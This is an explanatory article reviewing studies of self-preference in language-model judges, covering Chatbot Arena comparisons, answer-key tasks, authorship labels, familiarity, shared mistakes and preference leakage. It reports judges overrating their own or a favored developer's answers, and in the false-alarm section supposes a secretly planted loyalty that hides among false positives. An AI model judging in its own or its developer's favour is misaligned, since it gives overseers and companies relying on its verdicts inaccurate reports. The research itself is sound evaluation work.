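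A unanimous panel of twelve was not much better at predicting a vote than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. Part of the drop may come from the models being compared, since people often disagree about which of two good answers is better. The judges may also share tastes that most voters don't have, as they did in Żatuchin's analysis of product descriptions. There is only one vote on each comparison, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

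### Five judges and 4,000 votes

Han and Kim asked how much a company with no human ratings should trust an AI judge's result when a second AI judge from a different developer agrees with it.

Han and Kim used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena that users had voted on between April and July 2025. Nine models had written the answers, in 33 pairings. Five newer models served as judges, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google. None of them had written any of the answers, so the study measures how judges treat answers from related and competing models rather than their own. The judges didn't see the models' names. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

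They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, data and analysis before collecting the main results. This makes it harder to adjust a method until it produces an interesting finding. They departed from the plan twice, dropping a sixth judge because they hadn't opened the hosting account it needed, and changing how a majority vote treats ties. They made both changes after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges but before running the full analysis, and no hypothesis depended on the majority vote.

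Their first hypothesis was that judges would often disagree with people about individual answers but still rank the nine models in nearly the same order. It needs two measures. Cohen's kappa, for individual verdicts, corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Chen and colleagues' check, people and gold judges agreed on 74% of pairs. Given how often each chose the large model, they would have agreed on 0.66 × 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.37 = 54% of pairs by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.43.

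Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at every pair of ranked models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine models make 36 pairs. If a judge puts 30 of them in the same order as the voters and 6 in the opposite order, τ is (30 − 6)/36, or 0.667.

| Judge | Developer | κ | τ | Pairs in the voters' order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.302 | 0.889 | 34 |
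| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.266 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.217 | 0.667 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.202 | 0.667 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.052 | 0.167 | 21 |

The kappa values are low partly because Han and Kim kept only comparisons in which the voter chose a winner, so every tie a judge declared counts as a disagreement. Assuming votes and verdicts split evenly between the first and second answers, Flash-Lite matched the voter in about 70% of the comparisons where it picked a winner, and Luna in about 54%.

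Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8, but the actual median was 0.667. Even if the missing judge had reproduced the voters' ranking perfectly, the median of all six judges would have been 0.778, still below the prediction.

Opus gave the same verdict when the order of the answers changed in 89.4% of comparisons, the highest rate in the study, but Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with the human voters more often. Swapping the order is a good check for position bias, but a judge can pass it and still consistently favor one developer.

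### Which developers the judges favored

Han and Kim compared the average score a judge gave each developer's models with the score the voters gave them, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A lean of +0.10 means the judge's score was 0.10 higher than the voters', such as a 55% win rate instead of 45%. The last column subtracts a judge's average lean toward the other four developers from its lean toward its own developer.

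| Judge | Alibaba | Anthropic | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | Own developer minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.190 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.159 | −0.019 | +0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.169 | +0.072 | +0.091 | −0.154 | +0.002 | +0.129 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.032 | −0.104 | +0.126 | −0.066 | +0.099 | −0.136 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.145 | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.125 | −0.074 | −0.039 |
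| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.062 | −0.110 | +0.155 | −0.105 | +0.125 | +0.193 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favored their own developers' models, but Haiku rated its developer's models lower than people did. Luna showed no clear preference for or against OpenAI, because the confidence interval for its figure of −0.039 includes zero.

But Luna had the largest lean in the table, and it was toward a competitor, Anthropic. Calculated as in the last column, it was 0.36, about twice Opus's lean toward its own developer. A check for self-preference or family preference would not have detected this lean. Han and Kim don't identify the cause, and nothing suggests that anyone planned it.

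The last column can also overstate how much a judge favors its own developer. Flash-Lite's figure is +0.193 toward Google, but the same calculation gives all three Anthropic judges a lean of about 0.15 toward Google, so most of Flash-Lite's figure may reflect a preference that these judges share. Flash-Lite and Haiku have similar rows even though different companies made them, and Haiku's row is less similar to those of Opus and Sonnet. Every judge rated the Mistral and Alibaba models lower than people did, which a crossed panel without human votes couldn't have shown.

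The voters put the three Anthropic models in the last three places, while Opus and Sonnet moved one of them, Claude Opus 4, from seventh to fourth. Han and Kim suggest that larger judges may give more weight to whether an answer is correct and less to how it looks. If so, some of the larger judges' apparent favoritism would be better judgment. The votes record only what people preferred, so they can't test this explanation or show whether the judges or the voters were wrong.

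Han and Kim ran Luna with reasoning turned off, so it couldn't work through a comparison before answering, while Opus and Sonnet had a low level of reasoning. Haiku also ran without reasoning and matched the voters well, so turning reasoning off doesn't necessarily make a judge unreliable. But Luna may depend on reasoning more than Haiku does, and might behave differently with it on.

### When a second judge agrees

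To test what a second judge adds, Han and Kim looked at the 23 pairings in which the voters clearly preferred one model. They used only the three low-cost judges, one from each developer, and counted how often a judge reached a clear conclusion and how often that conclusion matched the voters' preference.

| Judge or judges | Clear conclusions (of 23) | Conclusions that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
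| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

When two judges reached the same conclusion, it matched the voters' 90% of the time on average, compared with 80% for a single judge. All of that gain came from pairing Luna with another judge. Requiring a second judge to agree removed six of Luna's seven mistakes and kept all seven of its correct conclusions. It also left 15 of the 23 comparisons without an answer, although Haiku or Flash-Lite alone would have answered nearly all of them correctly.

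Using Haiku and Flash-Lite together was no better than using either alone, because both made the same single mistake. Their agreement made the mistake look more certain. A company without human ratings would see only that two judges from different developers agreed, so it couldn't tell whether they were right or shared a mistake.

A second judge can reveal the first judge's favoritism only if their preferences differ. Luna rated Anthropic's models higher than the voters did, while Haiku and Flash-Lite rated them lower, so their ratings were well suited to exposing Luna's mistakes. Opus might have repeated some of those mistakes because it also rated Anthropic's models higher than the voters did, but Han and Kim didn't test that pair. A company could therefore choose judges from two different developers that both favor the same developer.

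Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge makes its average more precise but doesn't remove the bias. With only 25 verdicts on a pairing, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the voters' favorite in 22 of 23 cases. Opus failed in 8 cases and Luna in 16, even with the largest samples Han and Kim could test (up to 100 verdicts).

A single human vote is noisy, but many together are informative. All three low-cost judges disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons they all decided, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. A shared bias could explain this, but so could unusual votes. If voters picked the worse answer 15% of the time, three perfect judges would all disagree with the voter in 15% of comparisons, although independence would predict only 0.3%. When Han and Kim combined the votes for each pairing, the three judges shared only one mistake in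 23, which suggests that much of the disagreement was noise.

Human votes are also the hardest part of such a check to obtain. Han and Kim paid about $157 for the AI verdicts and used votes that were already public. A retailer checking its own judge would have to collect human ratings, and it would need a great many to detect rare favoritism. Wrongly favoring Alder once in 200 comparisons changes its win rate by half a percentage point, and estimating a win rate near 50% that precisely takes about 38,000 votes.

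## Studies on tasks with checkable answers

Human votes couldn't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 favored Anthropic's models or noticed correct answers that the voters had overlooked. Math problems, factual questions and programming tasks remove this doubt because an answer key or a set of tests determines the reference score, not anyone's taste.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle bought it for $40 minus a 15% discount and asks how much her refund will be. The correct answer is $34. If the Alder reply gives $34 and the Birch reply gives $36, an Alder judge that picks the Alder reply is right. If the amounts are swapped and the judge still picks the Alder reply, it has made a mistake in its own favor. It may have done so because it is partial to its own work or because it doesn't know how to calculate the refund, and the answer key isn't enough to tell which.

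### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used such tasks to separate harmful self-preference from legitimate self-preference, in which the judge's own answer really is better. (They are a different team from the one that devised the DBG score.)

The study tested eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 math problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge and a set of programming exercises. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, without the models' names, and could declare a tie.

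For their two main measures, Chen and colleagues kept only the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly:

justified share = votes for itself when its answer was right / all votes for itself

harmful rate = votes for itself when its answer was wrong / all questions where its answer was wrong

| Judge | Justified share: math | Facts | Code | Harmful rate: math | Facts | Code |
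|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8% | 33.3% | 53.4% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81.2% | 69.1% | 86.8% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 88.8% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

When the strongest models voted for themselves, they were usually right to do so. They were also better judges overall, since accuracy at a task correlated closely with accuracy at judging it (0.71 to 0.90, depending on the task). But Qwen2.5 72B still voted for itself most of the time when its answer was wrong and its opponent's was right. This harmful self-preference tended to be more common in more capable models, especially in math and factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence.

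The justified share mostly reflects how often the model is right, so a high share is weak evidence that a judge is fair. If Alder and Birch disagreed on 100 refund questions and Alder was right about 90 of them, an Alder judge that always voted for itself, without reading either reply, would have a justified share of 90% and a harmful rate of 100%.

The harmful rate is also hard to measure reliably for strong models, because they give few wrong answers. In math, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own wrong answer every time against five of its seven opponents, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The 86.2% average weights all seven opponents equally, but a strong model is seldom wrong when a weak one is right, so some of the 100% rates may come from a handful of questions.

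### Votes for another model's wrong answer

A judge can vote for its own wrong answer without being partial to it. If a model wrongly calculates a refund as $36 when it writes a reply, it may well get $36 again when it judges, and the correct reply will then look wrong. If it can't calculate the refund, it may guess and vote for itself half the time. In both cases, it could make the same mistake if another model had written the wrong reply.

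Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of the reported self-preference this explains. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than an opponent's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to that opponent, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for the substitute, averaging if several substitutes were available. They defined the judge's self-preference as the first probability minus the second, averaged over all the questions.

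In an invented example with four refund questions, the Alder judge got all four wrong and Birch got them all right. The substitutes are wrong answers from a third developer, Cedar.

| Question | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Probability of voting for Cedar's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
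| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

Without the correction, the judge seems to have a serious problem, because it votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time. But it votes for Cedar's wrong answers 55% of the time, which leaves only 5 percentage points of self-preference. A t-test shows whether a difference that size could be due to chance. It divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions:

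t = 0.05 / (0.058 / √4) ≈ 1.7

With four questions, a fair judge would produce a value at least this high about 9% of the time. The test therefore doesn't establish self-preference at the usual 5% threshold.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with this correction, including the one by Chen and colleagues and the one behind the DBG score. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' votes for other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. If every judge were fair, a 5% threshold would produce far fewer significant results, so the effect is still real. It remained for 7 of the 11 judges on factual questions and 7 on code, but only 2 on math.

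The table shows some of the results. The last column is the self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues report after the correction. The column before it is the uncorrected rate minus the last column.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answers | Votes for other models' worse answers | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
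| Qwen2.5 3B | Code | 50.1% | 50.5% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Code | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Math | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Facts | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The first row shows the tiny Qwen model that had a DBG score of 41.7 points. It voted for worse answers about half the time regardless of who wrote them, as a judge picking at random would. On code, Qwen2.5 3B had the highest uncorrected rate of the eleven judges and Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest, but after the correction the 72B model had the strongest self-preference and the 3B model had none.

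### How good the substitutes are

The correction works only if the substitute is about as good as the judge's own answer, so GPT-4's result on news summaries is doubtful. Its substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. A substitute only had to lose to the same opponent, so it could lose narrowly where GPT-4's summary lost badly. GPT-4 may have preferred the substitutes because they were better. The task also lacks the main advantage of a checkable answer, because another AI model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were worse.

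Wrong answers to a math problem are easier to match, but they can still differ. If the Alder judge's own answer is a $36 refund, it will tend to reject a Cedar reply that gives $20 and accept its own. That looks like self-preference, though the judge would have accepted $36 from any model. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version in which the substitute had to give the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over math, facts and code, Qwen2.5 72B's self-preference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Agreement with its own conclusion may explain part of Qwen2.5 72B's bias, but it can't explain all of the bias in either model.

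They also checked whether substitutes from the judge's own model family distorted the results, since a judge that prefers its own family might favor those too. Removing these substitutes made little difference.

A judge may still be biased even if its result loses statistical significance after the correction. In math, Qwen2.5 7B still favored its own wrong answers by 9.4 points after the correction, but the test included only 29 of them, and the result narrowly missed the 5% threshold. More questions might have confirmed a bias or shown that there was none.

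The correction also weakens the evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that harmful rates fell when judges reasoned step by step. For Qwen2.5 7B in math, the rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction, they found no consistent benefit from reasoning. With reasoning, the same model's self-preference rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points in math and fell from 10.3 to −4.8 on factual questions. Reasoning may help a judge solve the problem, and so make fewer mistakes about all the answers, without reducing its preference for its own.

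### Yes-or-no criteria that a program can check

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether using a yes-or-no rubric avoids self-preference. They had twelve models from five developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each judge the output of all twelve, one criterion at a time.

For two of their three tests, a program could check every verdict. One uses 541 prompts with simple instructions, such as writing without commas. The other uses 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge has to decide whether a piece of code passes each test. Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that the output had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed. They then compared the judge's own output with the output of models from other families:

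ratio = false-pass rate for its own output / average false-pass rate for unrelated models' output

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Task | False passes, own output | False passes, unrelated models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Code | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | Code | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
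| Qwen 3 235B | Code | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| GPT-5 | Instructions | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) |
| Qwen 3 235B | Instructions | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Instructions | 94.9% | 87.6% | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) |

On code, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. On simple instructions, only Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B did, and their ratios were small. GPT-5 failed 32 of the instructions and wrongly judged its own answer as a pass on 7 of those, which is too few cases to tell whether its ratio is above 1.

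GPT-5's ratio of 20 overstates the practical effect, because GPT-5 judges other models' code so accurately that the denominator is tiny. It failed 337 of the 5,685 tests and wrongly passed its own code on 128 of those, which raises its score by at most 2.3 percentage points. That could still change the order of two closely matched leading models.

Another possible explanation for the high ratio is that GPT-5 writes good code, so its remaining bugs may be hard for any judge to find. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. They also grouped outputs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest one.

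These checks make general difficulty an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out blind spots specific to GPT-5. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. GPT-5 may overlook a bug when judging code because it overlooked the same bug when writing it, yet easily spot a bug it would never have written. The results for related models fit this explanation. GPT-5 also wrongly passed code from GPT-oss-120B about 12 times as often as code from unrelated models, and GPT-oss-120B was more lenient toward GPT-5's code than toward its own. OpenAI's models may favor one another, or they may overlook the same bugs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need substitutes with the same bug, as in the stricter version of the test by Roytburg and colleagues.

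The third test uses 5,000 medical conversations and human-written criteria, many of them subjective. The baseline is a majority vote of five AI judges, which may share biases. After a correction for leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Both Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than answers from unrelated models.

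### How these results can all be true

Chen and colleagues counted every vote for a judge's own wrong answer, while Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the votes that another model's wrong answer would also have received. For Qwen2.5 72B in math, the first method gives 86.2% and the second gives 20 points. The first number matters more to a company that uses the model to choose between the model's own answers and a rival's, because a wrong verdict does the same damage whatever its cause. The second is a better measure of whether the model favors answers because they are its own.

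Pombal and colleagues' large ratios on code are also compatible with the small remainders that Roytburg and colleagues found for many judges. Little bias is left after the correction when a weak judge makes mistakes about every model's work. A strong judge catches most of the errors in other models' work, so its leniency toward its own is easier to detect. In both studies, some of the most capable judges had the largest bias. The task also matters, because noticing a comma takes little skill, while finding a bug requires following the program's logic.

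Self-preference may also depend on what a model has to do with its own text. In an experiment on revision, models from four families wrote drafts that broke a simple instruction. A program confirmed that each draft broke the instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft and a fresh model that had no part in writing it then each accepted or rejected the edit. Over 85 comparisons, the writers rejected valid edits 5.1 percentage points less often than the fresh models did (95% confidence interval from 12.9 points less often to 2.7 points more often). The experiment was too small to rule out effects below about 13 points. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the instructions were simple and the models had to assess a specific correction instead of choosing between two complete answers.

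### False alarms

Counting how often a judge wrongly voted for its own answer would have made every judge that Roytburg and colleagues tested look suspect, including some that treated their own answers no differently from other models' answers. These false positives matter even more when a judge is suspected of having a deliberately planted loyalty, because such loyalties are presumably rare.

Suppose an auditor tests 100 judges, one of which someone has secretly trained to favor Alder. The test always flags the disloyal judge, but it also flags 10% of the fair ones, or about 10 judges, so each accusation has about a 1 in 11 chance of being right. If the test flags half of the fair judges, the chance drops to about 1 in 50. A developer that had planted a loyalty could then point to the other judges that failed the same test.

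Roytburg and colleagues' method could be adapted to look for a planted loyalty. To check whether a Birch judge secretly favors Alder, an auditor could give it wrong answers from Alder and equally wrong answers from other developers, then see whether it accepts Alder's more often. The other developers' answers would have to match Alder's in every respect except the one that the loyalty depends on. If the judge favors answers that recommend Alder's shopping app, and the other developers' answers recommend it too, the comparison won't reveal the loyalty. The auditor therefore needs some idea of what the judge might be loyal to.

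Stricter tests are also more likely to miss a planted loyalty, especially one that rarely affects a verdict. For Qwen2.5 7B, for example, it is hard to reach a conclusion from only 29 wrong answers. Whoever planted the loyalty could also limit it to questions of tone or judgment, which have no answer key.

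## Experiments on what causes the favoritism

An answer key can show that a judge accepts its own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, but not why. An Alder judge that accepts a wrong refund from Alder may recognize its own writing, find the phrasing familiar, or make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the reply. If the prompt identifies the author, the judge may also react to that. The best way to separate these causes is to change one and see whether the verdicts change. Some of the best-known studies show only correlations.

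### Self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. In the paper, self-recognition means only that a model can pick out text it generated, not that it has any concept of itself.

The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also included summaries by people. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model, and asked in one prompt which was better and in another which it had written. They recorded the probability the model assigned to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models.

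Next, they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%. Across the trained models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with accuracy, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

To check that training itself wasn't responsible, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These copies fell on the same line. They take this as support for their explanation, but there is a simpler one. The prompts for the two questions were very similar, and both asked for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to answer "Which one did you write?" may go on answering that question when asked which summary is better. Similarly, a model trained to pick the longer summary may do so whatever the question. The two scores would then rise and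 fall together even if recognition had no effect on preference.

If that were the whole explanation, a model's answers to the two questions should match more closely after training. The evidence is mixed. On one dataset, the correlation between a model's confidence that it wrote a summary and its confidence that the summary was better rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

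Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also had no human ratings of the summaries, so some of the preference may have been deserved. Later researchers accept that recognition and preference are correlated but still dispute the cause.

### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity with perplexity, which is based on token likelihood:

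perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to a judge. The averages that Awuni and colleagues measured correspond to perplexities of about 2 for text from a judge's own family and 4 for other text.

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two answers and a human vote. They grouped the pairs by how much more familiar one answer was than the other, then compared how often the judge and the voters picked the first answer in each group. Four of six judges favored familiar answers more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested afterward.

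They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For four of the six judges, win rates were similar in both groups at the same difference in perplexity. If this holds generally, an Alder judge would favor a Birch reply as much as an equally familiar Alder reply. Alder replies would win more often only because the judge usually finds them more familiar.

This result is only a correlation, like the 61% drop in the family coefficient that Awuni and colleagues found when they included token likelihood, because nobody changed how familiar the text was. Chen and colleagues, who developed the DBG score, came closer to testing cause. They found that the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training both influenced self-preference, and that both could help reduce it.

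The familiarity explanation has also not been tested for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias in the study, because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain its perplexity values. GPT-4's verdicts matched the voters' 94.5% of the time when voters preferred its answer, but only about 42% of the time when they preferred the other answer, a gap of 0.52.

Careless votes could explain part of this gap. GPT-4 was much stronger than most of its opponents, and voters preferred its answer in 1,960 comparisons and the other answer in 278. If 5% of all votes went to the worse answer, about 100 of those 278 defeats would be mistakes. Even a judge that always picked the better answer would then have a gap of about 0.36.

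One of the examples suggests another cause. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see physical objects. The voter preferred the plain list, as did GPT-3.5 as a judge, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that when two answers are about equally good, an advanced model may choose the one that better follows the policies it learned in training. This preference for a way of answering could persist even if someone reworded the text.

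### Similar mistakes

A judge may also favor models that are similar to it, including those from other developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity by comparing how models answer multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the paper's measure, CAPA, corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy, using the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

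Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same ability would reach:

expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (m − 1)

Here p and q are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option, and m is the number of options. Suppose an Alder model and a Birch model each assign an average of 0.7 to the correct option on four-option questions. Unrelated models would agree 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52% of the time. If these two agree 76% of the time, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5, which means they tend to make the same mistakes.

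Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult multiple-choice questions and used the answers to score how similar models were. The models also answered the same questions in their own words, and nine judges marked those answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84.

Part of this correlation reflects ability, because a strong model answers more questions correctly and also resembles a strong judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

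Goel and colleagues compare this with human interviewers who favor candidates similar to themselves. But a judge could produce the same result without favoring similar models. Without an answer key, it accepts any wrong answer it would have given, so a model that tends to make the same mistakes benefits most often. To find out whether similarity matters beyond this, researchers would have to compare how a judge marks the same wrong answer from a similar and a dissimilar model. The closest evidence is the stricter test by Roytburg and colleagues, in which some judges still favored their own wrong answers over identical ones from other models.

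Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so choosing a judge from a different developer may not prevent shared mistakes.

### Labels that say who wrote it

Panickssery and colleagues also labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary with their own name on it, even though the other model had written it. On the other collection, swapping the labels made no clear difference, and Llama 2 showed no clear change on either.

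The KAIST study *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* isolated the effect of labels by removing differences in writing style. It gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. The judges rated these 300 selections instead of written stories. A simple program could still identify the model behind 50.7% of the selections, compared with 10% by chance.

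In the first experiment, the judges rated every selection without labels, from 1 to 7 on four criteria. After adjustments for selection quality and judge strictness, judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher. But two judges gave nearly the same scores to everything, and without them the difference was only 0.003 points.

The second experiment used 40 pairs of selections per judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one from another model that the judge had rated about equally in the first experiment. The judge scored each selection both when it was labeled as the judge's own and when it was labeled as another language model's, so half of the labels were false. None of the labels named a model, so reputation couldn't influence the scores.

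| Who made the selection | Average score when labeled as the judge's own | Average score when labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label raised the score by 0.43 points, with effects ranging from 0.29 for coherence to 0.57 for how well the story elements worked together. Who had actually made the selection had almost no effect, partly because the experiment deliberately paired selections that the judge had already rated as equal.

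Compared with their scores without labels, six of the ten judges raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, added 0.30 points when the label was its own and subtracted 0.34 when it was another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a clear change only for selections labeled as its own, which it scored higher, and GPT-5.5 only for those labeled as another model's, which it scored lower.

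The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the models had written and another model had edited into a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The label's effect therefore depends on the criterion.

Labels can't explain why judges favor their own answers when no labels are shown. In the panel of clinical questions, judges did this without labels, and showing the names didn't increase the bias. Labels matter most in systems that tell a model it is looking at its own work, for example when asking it to revise a draft.

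Real names can also affect scores through reputation. The KAIST study cites an experiment in which Saraf and colleagues changed the labels on blog posts. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so the Gemini judge appeared to be biased against itself. This is provider favoritism without self-preference, because judges favored the name "Claude" whether or not Anthropic had made those judges.

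The study also argues that its first experiment counts against familiarity as a cause, because each judge's own choices should have been the most familiar to it, yet it didn't favor them. But Wataoka and colleagues measured familiarity with wording, and every selection drew on the same 200 sentences. If familiar wording causes self-preference, the preference should have disappeared in this experiment, as it did. Self-recognition also fits the result, since a judge may have been unable to recognize its own choices without any of its own writing. Measuring the probability each judge assigned to each selection would have helped to separate the two explanations.

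### Judges with different characters

Developers also train models to have a particular character, such as consistent values and a manner of speaking. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), an informal study on the forum LessWrong, models trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories. They only slightly favored stories by models with the same character or from the same family. Judges were also no better at recognizing the writer's character when the writer came from the same family.

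If more careful work confirms this, training a judge's character may change the standards it applies to everyone more than it makes the judge favor models like itself. A developer could then change many verdicts just by giving its model a new personality. Someone comparing the model's scores before and after might suspect favoritism when only its general standards had changed.

### Preference leakage

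The studies of similarity compared models that already existed. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models more similar to a judge by training them on text the judge had written. Developers commonly have a strong model write training examples, which a new model, called the student, learns to imitate.

Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships that can lead a judge to overrate such a student. The judge may be the same model that generated the student's training data, one of the two models may be derived from the other through further training or by training on its output, or the two may belong to the same model family.

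In the main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, then did the same with a Qwen model. They started from versions that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, because versions with that training might already have been trained on other models' output. The newly trained models then answered questions from two standard tests, and the three original models judged the answers in pairs.

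The leakage score shows how much better the students do with their own teachers as judges. For teachers A and B, it is:

leakage score = ½ × [(W(A, A) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B, B) − M(B)) / M(B)]

W(A, A) is the win rate of A's student when A is the judge. M(A) is the average of that win rate and the same student's win rate when B is the judge. The terms for B are defined the same way.

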